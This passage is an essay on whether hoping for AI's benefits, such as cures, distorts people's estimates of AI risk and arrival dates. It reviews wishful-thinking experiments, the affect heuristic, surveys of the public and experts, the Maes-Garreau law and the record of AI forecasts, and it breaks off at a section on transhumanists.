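However, a rational person can look biased in this kind of test. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a certain disease and that her own risk is half the average, or 20%. She learns that the real average is 30%. If her risk is still half the average, she should lower her estimate to 15%. But a researcher who compares the 30% with her original 20% will classify it as bad news and count her correct revision as a refusal to accept it. The researcher will make the opposite mistake with people who think their risk is above average, but they are less common. In Garrett and Sharot's study, 84% of participants rated their own risk below the average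 person's.

Garrett and Sharot therefore also sorted the news by whether the real average was better or worse than each person's estimate of the average. Participants still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news. They showed the same pattern when estimating the average person's risk, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' starting estimates and how much good and bad news they had received.

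However, critics such as Shah and colleagues (2016) argue that ordinary rational updating can produce these results, as Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) note in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Burton and colleagues (2022) found the same lopsided pattern for life events that were neither good nor bad, where people had nothing to hope for, so the method itself can create the pattern.

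Critics have raised a similar objection to the older finding that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate it by imagining people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), that 6% would answer +3 and the other 94% might answer −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism even though everyone is right. The scale does not go high enough for the few high answers to balance the many low ones.

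Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for such problems and found no optimism. In two of them, people thought severe misfortunes were more likely than neutral events. Their criticism does not apply to the card or election experiments, which varied the prize or the news at random and did not ask people to compare themselves with an average person. But it removes one popular reason for believing that people are generally too optimistic about danger.

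### The threat of a shock or a loss

Most of the laboratory experiments offered people something to gain. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear would have a stronger effect, because people facing a threat can feel better at once by believing it is not there. They tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people.

In the first, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, there was a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful electric shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, but a correct answer could earn money, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

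Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting each person's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who tends to see patterns as safe will be more accurate on the safe ones. The researchers kept switching which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

| Experiment | Participants | What was at stake | Task | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
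|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Loss of £1 | Judge which way eight patterns mostly tilt | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Loss of £1 | Say whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | 8 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Loss of £0.50 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Gain of £0.50 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | −5 |

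Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78% of safe patterns and 70% of dangerous ones. In rounds without a threat, their accuracy fell between the two figures, as expected if wishful thinking caused the gap. If fear had made them careless instead, they should have been most accurate in those rounds. Some participants may have believed that their answers controlled the losses, but those who knew otherwise were about as biased as the rest.

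The first experiment also asked people how confident they were, with a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Confidence shifted by about as much as accuracy did. In the card games, by contrast, desire changed people's predictions but not their probability estimates. Card players know the exact odds, whereas someone who has glimpsed a blurry pattern has to judge the odds from unclear evidence, which a wish can distort.

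Ambiguity increased the bias in all four experiments. With shocks, the gap was about 2 points for patterns that were easy or moderately hard to read and about 8 points for the hardest. People who were more biased in one half of the rounds also tended to be more biased in the other half, and some consistently leaned towards the worse outcome.

Paying people more for accuracy had little effect. In the third experiment, the researchers raised the possible bonus for a correct answer from £0.05 to £10. People reported concentrating harder, but they became neither more accurate nor less biased. The fourth experiment gave them up to 40 seconds to study the dots, so that effort could improve their accuracy. A larger bonus then reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted the dots. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias whatever the bonus.

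The fifth experiment compared losses with gains in two groups that could each expect to finish with about £8. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time the good pattern appeared. The group facing losses leaned towards the safe pattern by 14 points. The group hoping for gains leaned slightly the other way, towards seeing no gain. Some of them may have been hedging, since a correct "no gain" answer gave them a chance of an accuracy bonus that would partly make up for the missed gain. Among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, this pessimism was too small to distinguish from chance.

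This could explain why earlier laboratory experiments, which mostly used gains, had such mixed results. It doesn't show that hope never distorts belief. The football fans cared about winning but also dreaded losing, and the study of them could not separate the two.

### Comfort now against the cost of error

Economists often explain wishful thinking as a trade-off in which a comforting belief makes people feel better now but may lead them into harmful mistakes later. They have applied the idea to investors, voters and people at risk of Huntington's disease who avoid being tested. Engelmann and colleagues built a simple model of this trade-off for their experiments.

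Suppose that a participant's honest view is that she saw the dangerous pattern with probability *h*. She can persuade herself of a lower probability, *c*, and feel less anxious while she waits. This has two costs. She is more likely to miss the prize for accuracy, and it takes mental effort to believe something against the evidence. In the model, both costs grow with the square of the distance between *h* and *c*, so a small self-deception costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. The belief that leaves her best off is

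*c* = *h* − (*σ* × *q* × *Z*) / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *σ* is how much she suffers from anticipating a shock, *q* is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and *Z* is how bad the shock is. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard the evidence makes it for her to deceive herself. If *σ* × *q* × *Z* is 1, *M* is 2 and *λ* is 4, she lowers an honest estimate of 50% by 10 percentage points, to 40%. Raising the prize to 12 would halve the distortion, and making the shock twice as bad would double it.

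The model correctly predicts that clearer evidence reduces the bias, but its other predictions do poorly. Larger prizes did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased the bias by less than 3 points, which could have been due to chance. People do not seem to weigh pros and cons as the formula requires.

Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit, which depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, but cannot go beyond it. On this view, a frightened person believes the most comforting thing that the evidence allows. Larger stakes don't change this belief unless they lead the person to find better evidence, as they did for some of the people who counted dots.

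### How markets can spread a weak bias

Krizan and Windschitl noted that people in card experiments often place larger bets on outcomes they want. In one study, 62% of participants bet more on desirable outcomes and 23% did the reverse. This does not prove that they thought those outcomes were more likely, since people may just dislike betting against themselves. But even a bias that is weak in each person can grow when people learn from one another.

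However, people cannot see why someone else made a bet. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert and Bloomfield, 2009) reports two experiments with small laboratory financial markets. When some traders bet heavily on the outcome they wanted, others took them to have favorable information and raised their own estimates. Trading therefore made wishful thinking worse, although economists usually expect markets to correct individual errors.

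A person who sees investors putting huge sums into AI might similarly conclude that they have studied the risks and found them small. But some investors may simply want AI to succeed, and others may have thought only about profits.

### What changes when the outcome is AI

The bias tends to be strongest where the evidence is least clear, and the evidence about AI catastrophe is very unclear. A person who wants to believe the risk is low can find an expert who gives a low estimate, without denying any plain fact.

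Feedback on AI risk will also come late. Football fans stayed biased even though they learned the score every week. People estimating the danger of AI have no such regular check, and a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through five years safely.

Being wrong about AI also has no consequences for most people in daily life, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens. In the trade-off model, this would make them more biased toward comforting beliefs. The payment results suggest that it may matter less than the model implies, because people did not become much less biased when errors were expensive.

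The findings on fear are harder to apply to AI, because people may fear death both from AI and from illnesses it could cure. The loss experiments suggest that a sick man's dread of dying may distort his beliefs more than the appeal of abundance does. But he needs the comfort of believing he will live, which could lead him to overestimate how soon a cure will come. None of these experiments tested whether such a wish would also make a separate event, such as a catastrophe, seem less likely to him.

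Fear of AI could lower estimates of its risk in the same way. If people tend to see a safe pattern when they fear a shock, they may also see a safe technology when they fear extinction. A healthy 30-year-old who expects nothing from AI could underestimate its danger just because she can't bear to think about it. The removed-benefit test wouldn't detect this, because giving her a cure for a disease she doesn't have wouldn't change her fear.

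Fear can also raise people's estimates of how likely a bad outcome is. In the studies by Harris and colleagues, people sometimes overestimated the chance of severe events, and some participants who faced shocks or losses expected the worse outcome. People who expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment may do the same with AI.

The experiments also give little indication of how large any effect would be. Their participants waited seconds for a small shock or loss, while fears about death and AI last for years. Making the loss 50 times as large did not clearly produce a much greater bias, so a much greater fear may not either. The football fans' shift of about 20 points in close games is among the largest effects, but it was a shift in predictions, which desire affects more than it affects probability estimates. Even half that shift could turn an unbiased estimate of 15% into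 5%. This could change someone's mind about whether to slow AI down, but it would explain only a small part of the disagreement between people who put the risk near zero and people who think catastrophe is almost certain.

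## Do large benefits make risks look smaller?

The card and election experiments tested whether people expect the outcome they want. Someone who hopes AI will cure heart disease could make a different mistake and see AI itself as safer because it may bring a cure. Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades with technologies such as nuclear power. They found that good news about a technology's benefits can make people rate it as less risky, though the effect is modest.

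### The affect heuristic

Societies put up with dangerous technologies that are useful, such as cars, and usually ban or abandon those that are dangerous and useless. Risk and benefit should therefore tend to rise together among the technologies that people actually use.

Most people tend to see things with high benefits as having low risks, and the reverse. They tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this link with two different measures and traced it to people's overall opinion of each technology. When people liked something, they tended to judge it both useful and safe.

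Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it. This shortcut is called the affect heuristic, "affect" being the psychologists' word for feeling. To work out how dangerous nuclear power is, a person would have to recall accident records and compare them with those of other energy sources. It is much quicker to rely on a general feeling about nuclear power. People use the same feeling to judge how useful it is, so someone who likes nuclear power tends to see it as both safer and more useful. The shortcut does not require a personal stake, so a healthy person who is impressed by AI's medical promise could underestimate AI's risks in the same way a patient could.

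Another possible explanation is that people weigh the risk against the benefit and call the risk low when the benefit outweighs it. A patient who calls an operation "low risk" for this reason would be accepting the risk, and his estimate of the danger could still be accurate.

Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 students in Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had only five seconds for each rating. The inverse link was stronger among these hurried students, whose risk and benefit ratings had an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 for the others, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. If the link came from weighing risks against benefits, which takes time, hurrying should have weakened it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people rely more on feeling when they have less time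 to think.

### Changing only the benefits

A second experiment tested causation more directly. Finucane and colleagues asked just over 200 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. One group read only about large benefits, another only about small benefits, a third only about high risks and a fourth only about low risks. The text on the large benefits of nuclear power, for example, explained that it does not depend on imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity, but did not mention safety.

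In 10 of the 12 comparisons, a text about either risk or benefit also moved readers' rating of the other in the direction that the affect heuristic predicts. That rating should not have changed if people judged risk and benefit separately. After students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.5 to 6.6, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although they had learned nothing new about its benefits.

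The heuristic describes a tendency in a group and is a poor guide to what one person will do. Among individual students, the texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts.

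| What the text described | Rating of the other quality | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Small benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

People who read about large benefits lowered their risk ratings by 0.62 points. Some of that drop may have come from rating the same thing twice, because people who read about small benefits also lowered their ratings slightly. The difference between the two groups, 0.48 points or about a twentieth of the scale, is a fairer measure of the effect of reading about large benefits. Reading a single paragraph about food preservatives is a weak test, though, compared with hearing for years that AI will end disease.

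Reading that a technology had small benefits did not make people think it was riskier. The two exceptions in the original experiment also involved texts about small benefits. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such texts may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. If AI follows the same pattern, someone who gives up hope of a cure may still see AI as safe, so the removed-benefit test could miss an effect of hope on their view of the risk.

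Neither experiment showed that feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues note that people may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Participants may also have weighed the risks against the benefits. A student who had just read how useful nuclear power is might call it less risky because the benefits now seemed to make up for the danger, while thinking an accident just as likely as before. Since nobody had to state a probability, the results don't show whether participants thought the risk was lower or found the same risk more acceptable.

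Some of the change in perceived risk may have been reasonable. The text on benefits included the fact that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could infer that plants in such wide use must be fairly safe. For advanced AI, similar reasoning suggests more danger, because a system that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases could probably also help someone design a dangerous virus. A person who learns that AI will be more useful in medicine than she thought therefore has some reason to raise her estimate of the danger, and it would be a mistake to lower it because she now likes AI more.

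### What people in Germany think of AI

The inverse link also appears when people rate AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from improving health to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value.

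Across the 71 statements, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.52. This is weak evidence of the cognitive bias the researchers see in it. Criminals misusing AI would be harmful and useless to most people, while better health would be plainly good, so anyone who understands the statements will give ratings that produce a negative correlation.

Comparing people is more informative than comparing statements. People who gave AI higher risk ratings on average also gave it lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64. That is strong for a survey, and it means that differences in one rating account for about 41% of the differences in the other. A small part of the correlation may come from chance, since a person who happened to get mostly grim statements would rate AI as both riskier and less useful.

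Benefits counted for more than risks in people's overall opinions. When Brauner and colleagues used both ratings to predict how positively people saw each statement, benefit had a weight of about 0.7 and risk about −0.5. This may not hold everywhere. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues found nearly equal weights among 60 people in China, 0.48 for benefit and −0.46 for risk, though that sample is too small to represent the country.

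### How experts differ from the public

One might expect AI researchers to judge risks and benefits more independently of each other than the public does, because they know more about both. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academics who work on AI and the German public responded to the same statements.

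| | Public (1,100 people) | Experts (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk rating, from −100 to +100 | 35 | 19 |
| Average benefit rating, from −100 to +100 | −5 | 15 |
| Correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of benefit in overall opinion | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Weight of risk in overall opinion | −0.36 | −0.20 |

The link between risk and benefit was about half as strong among the experts as among the public. This fits the idea that people who know a subject well rely less on a general feeling about it. But risk also had less influence on the experts' overall opinions. They gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, compared with twice as much for the public.

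An expert who rates a risk as high and still sees AI very positively is closer to accepting the danger than to underestimating it. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make its risks matter less to experts. The result could also arise because people who already give those risks less weight are more likely to choose AI careers. The researchers found many of the experts through their own academic contacts, and 77 of the 119 came from Germany, so the results may not apply to people who build the most advanced systems.

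Experts who saw more benefit in AI also rated the developments in the survey as more likely to happen (correlation 0.40). Their risk ratings had no clear link with how likely they thought the developments were. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible belief that AI will be useful if it becomes very capable.

The survey's risk ratings are hard to interpret as estimates of danger. The public rated the risk of "destroys humanity" at 42 and "knows everything about me" at 61. Hardly anyone can think that losing their privacy would be worse than human extinction. People may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or because they found it harder to imagine vividly. If a rating mixes probability, severity and feeling, it can fall even when the person's estimate of the probability stays the same.

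### Why the surveys cannot show cause

Brauner and colleagues collected each participant's ratings once and did not change what anyone believed about AI's benefits. As with the survey of experts on when to build AGI, expecting large benefits could make people rate the risks lower, seeing little risk could make them rate the benefits higher, or a general liking for AI could produce both ratings.

The researchers measured some traits that could explain such a liking. Age, gender, comfort with technology and knowledge of AI together explained about 6% of the differences in risk ratings and 10% of those in benefit ratings, too little to account for much of a link of −0.64. Trust in AI companies could explain more of it, as could a habit of choosing the favorable end of every scale.

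The survey's format may also have strengthened the link. Participants gave 75 ratings, scoring 15 statements on five scales each, and half of the participants finished the whole survey in under ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the survey captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments. Finucane's students showed a stronger link when they had to hurry, so people who have thought about AI for years may show a weaker link than these participants did.

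It is also hard to tell from the German data whether people who value cures think extinction is less likely. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from 71, so the chance that a person rated any particular pair is (15 × 14) / (71 × 70), or about 4%. Only about 46 of the 1,100 participants would have rated both "improves our health" and "destroys humanity".

### Hope and worry in the same people

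If hope for cures makes AI look safer, that hope is common enough to affect public opinion, but worry is common too. In a survey Anthropic ran in November and December 2025, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% were worried about job losses and 52% about misinformation. More people worried about criminals and terrorists using AI than about AI "going rogue".

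At least 12% of Americans both hoped for cures and worried about jobs, because the shares who did each add up to 112%. The true figure is probably much higher, but Anthropic did not compare the worries of people who hoped for cures with those of everyone else.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how many people see AI as both risky and beneficial in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 American adults how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society. About 86% thought it would be at least somewhat risky and 75% at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% must have thought it would be both. About 49% chose one of the two highest levels of risk and 26% one of the two highest levels of benefit, but these could be entirely different people.

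In Eom and colleagues' survey, about 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, while 27% thought that creating it was wrong whatever the benefits. Few respondents thought AI was safe, so many of the 36% probably see some risk and accept it.

Most people who believe AI could be catastrophic do not treat it as urgent. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

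The headline overstates the result, because a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. The poll did not ask about hopes, so it can't show whether the promise of cures makes people less concerned. These voters clearly still see a worrying level of risk, though, and may never have weighed it against any benefit. Some of the public's apparent calm about AI may therefore have little to do with hope.

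### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these researchers told people about AI's medical benefits and then asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was. An experiment could do this by giving two randomly assigned groups different texts about the same future AI system. One group would read that it will cure heart disease and cancer, and the other that it will solve equally hard problems in astronomy, which few people have a personal reason to want solved. Both texts would describe the system as equally capable and not mention safety, so that neither group had better evidence about the danger.

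Everyone would then estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and give the highest probability at which they would still want companies to build it. If the medical text lowered people's estimates, hope would have made the risk look smaller to them. If it only raised the highest probability they would tolerate, they would be accepting a larger risk for the sake of the cures.

The Harvard survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a good model for the first question, because it told people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded. Without that assumption, readers of the medical text might change their estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI less. The Harvard survey offered ranges of probability, but an experiment should ask for an exact number, because a small shift would leave most people in the same range.

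The experiment would need to be large. If the answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 percentage points and the medical text lowered the average by 2.5 points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also include enough seriously ill people to analyze separately, since a healthy student may find the promise of a cure pleasant without needing it to be true. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect outlasts the mood the text created.

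## Do people predict that AI will arrive in time to save them?

Researchers have found almost no link between when people predict powerful AI will arrive and how long those people can expect to live. If hope affected forecasts, a 70-year-old man who needs AI to cure his heart disease within ten years or so should expect it sooner than a 30-year-old woman who wants it for her old age and can wait fifty. Comparing predicted dates with life expectancy therefore lets researchers look for wishful thinking without asking people what they want. In recent forecasts, most people have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve, whereas this kind of hope would lead them to overestimate it.

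### Where the idea came from

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this technology, and compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

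Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine retold this story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, and drew a general rule from it. His Maes-Garreau law says that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Joel Garreau was a journalist who had seen the same habit in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly also charted predictions of the Singularity, the moment when smarter-than-human AI starts to change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming, as Kelly did, that they would live to 100.

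Some individual forecasts fit the law well. The futurist Leonhard was 56 when he wrote in *Why the Singularity is certain to happen in my own lifetime* that the Singularity was at most 20 to 25 years away, when he would be 76 to 81. But a 25-year-old who made the same forecast would expect the Singularity by the age of 50, and nobody would suspect her of choosing the date to save herself.

### What the law predicts

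Kelly's wording is too easy to satisfy. A young forecaster may have 60 years left, and people who expect a technology in 300 years rarely write about it. Most published dates would therefore fall within the forecaster's lifetime even without wishful thinking.

A stricter version of the claim, closer to what Maes reported, is that people expect the technology to arrive just before they die. If all forecasters expect to live to 80, each should predict a wait of about 80 years minus their current age.

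| Age in 2026 | Predicted date if people expect AI just before they die at 80 | Predicted date if everyone expects AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2076 | 2046 |
| 50 | 2056 | 2046 |
| 70 | 2036 | 2046 |

On the strict version, older people should give nearer dates, and the dates should cluster around each forecaster's expected death.

### What the tests found

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Of those, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after it, about nine would have fallen in that window by chance, so the predictions hardly cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths.

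A later analysis of the same collection, in AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the strict law held, the correlation would be near −1. Age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation between forecasts.

People who publish predictions may be unusual, so surveys of researchers are a useful check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. More senior researchers gave slightly later dates, the opposite of what the law predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The dates varied far more by where researchers had studied. Those with first degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America.

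*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a similar 2019 survey of 289 researchers. This time, researchers who had graduated longer ago gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was again within the margin of error.

The surveys are a weak test of how people forecast near the end of life, because many of the researchers were young. Half of those in the 2016 survey had careers of six years or less. Their combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 45 years, so a 35-year-old who agreed with it would see an even chance of its arriving by age 80. Senior researchers gave about the same date, so the forecast doesn't appear to follow the law, even though it fits a younger researcher's lifespan.

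The forecasts have also changed much faster than people's life expectancies. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably did more to change their minds than any new worry about dying.

The Maes-Garreau law may still hold for mind uploading, the technology that Maes studied. As AI Impacts points out, copying a mind into a computer would save a person from death directly, while human-level AI might not. But anyone who thinks human-level AI would quickly produce a cure has almost as much reason to want it to arrive before they die.

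### Hopes that do not depend on age

Comparing younger and older people's predictions can't detect a hope that both groups share. A 30-year-old may want AI soon because her father is ill or because she hates her job. If hope led everyone to predict AI ten years earlier, the correlation between age and predicted date would still be zero.

AI Impacts therefore suggested another test, which is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of researchers, expecting a better outcome for humanity made almost no difference to when they predicted AI would arrive. This is fairly good evidence that hope doesn't strongly affect researchers' predictions, although someone can think AI will benefit humanity without needing it much themselves.

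The American public has predicted very early dates for advanced AI, without much hope that it will be beneficial. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by around 2061, using a somewhat stricter definition. More Americans expected such machines to be harmful than beneficial, and 12% thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

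Researchers' estimates of the danger vary a little with experience. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 48.0% of those who had spent 20 or more years in their field. This pattern would appear if older researchers played down the danger because they needed AI sooner. But the gap was only about three points for people who had started a PhD by 2003, and PhD start date is probably a better guide to age. Long-serving researchers may also be less worried because they have heard earlier alarms about AI that came to nothing.

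### The error in the 2012 paper

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise did not help. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in 2016 that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded the basis for each prediction, such as a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and some people, including Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

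The error does not affect the age test, which did not use that column, or the finding that about 36% of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Critics attribute this preference to another kind of self-interest. A date 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important now, and nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career.

When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Selection, expertise or hope could each explain the gap.

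### Who forecast AI best

Most of the forecasts in the 18 months that Todd scored underestimated AI progress. If hope made people expect AI too soon, they should have overestimated it. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

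| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
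| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Hundreds of important problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He attributes his mistakes partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a system's score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal step later may take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

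Not all forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

The tendency to underestimate AI is also fairly recent. Researchers' forecasts in the 2016 survey implied that about four of its milestones would happen by the start of 2022. Two did, a gap small enough to be chance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed the same survey after ChatGPT appeared, judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

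Skeptics often point to the many early predictions of human-level AI that failed, of which Armstrong and Sotala found 15 in their collection. These forecasters were clearly too optimistic, but they are not a fair sample, because a prediction can only fail once its date has passed, as with a 1965 prediction that AI would arrive by 1985. A prediction made the same year for 2100 can't fail for decades.

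### Are short timelines wishful?

The recent record of AI forecasts makes it harder to dismiss a forecast as wishful just because it gives an early date. The people who expected the fastest progress came closest to being right, and superforecasters did badly although they had no obvious stake in AI. Skeptics who attributed the early dates to hope and moved their own dates later to compensate would have made their forecasts worse.

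An accurate forecast can still be wishful thinking, since someone who expects AI soon because he is afraid of dying will be right if progress happens to be fast. The accuracy of the forecasts in Todd's comparison also depends largely on how fast AI improved over the same 18 months, so they are closer to a single test than to dozens of independent ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might have been more accurate than the company leaders.

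Company leaders have advantages as forecasters, and motives other than hope. They see their own models before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also need investors, which gives them a reason to name early dates whatever they privately believe. Where their forecasts were wrong, they were still too optimistic. A delay of up to a year matters little to most people, but if a five-year promise slipped in the same proportion, it could take 15 years, and a 70-year-old waiting for treatment might be 85 by then. Nobody knows whether longer forecasts slip in this way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports leaders' predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, most of which can't be judged yet.

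### Why being right about capability is not enough

Forecasters who are good at predicting one thing about AI may be poor at predicting another. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the dates researchers gave for human-level AI and the dates they gave for nearer milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, even though they underestimated AI's progress.

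In an expert panel described by Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. The least optimistic quarter also gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The same group could still be right about drugs, because cures depend on clinical trials as well as on AI.

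A good record of predicting AI capability is even weaker evidence about safety. An executive who correctly predicted how quickly AI would improve has earned some trust about when more powerful systems will arrive, but not about whether people will be able to control them. Faster progress may even increase the danger, since it leaves less time to develop and test safeguards. In the 2019 survey, 11% of researchers were certain that human-level AI would be good for humanity, giving no probability to a neutral or bad outcome, and even a perfect record of predicting test scores could not justify that certainty.

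## Why did transhumanists divide over the dangers of AI?

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome aging, disease and other limits of human biology. Since the 1990s, many of them have wanted superintelligence because they expected it to let them live for centuries or longer. Some dismissed the danger of AI, but others wrote many of the first detailed warnings, so wanting superintelligence was not enough to make people overlook its danger. The two sides shared most of their hopes but disagreed about whether a superintelligence would behave well without careful design and whether a delay would make it safer.

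### The first singularitarians

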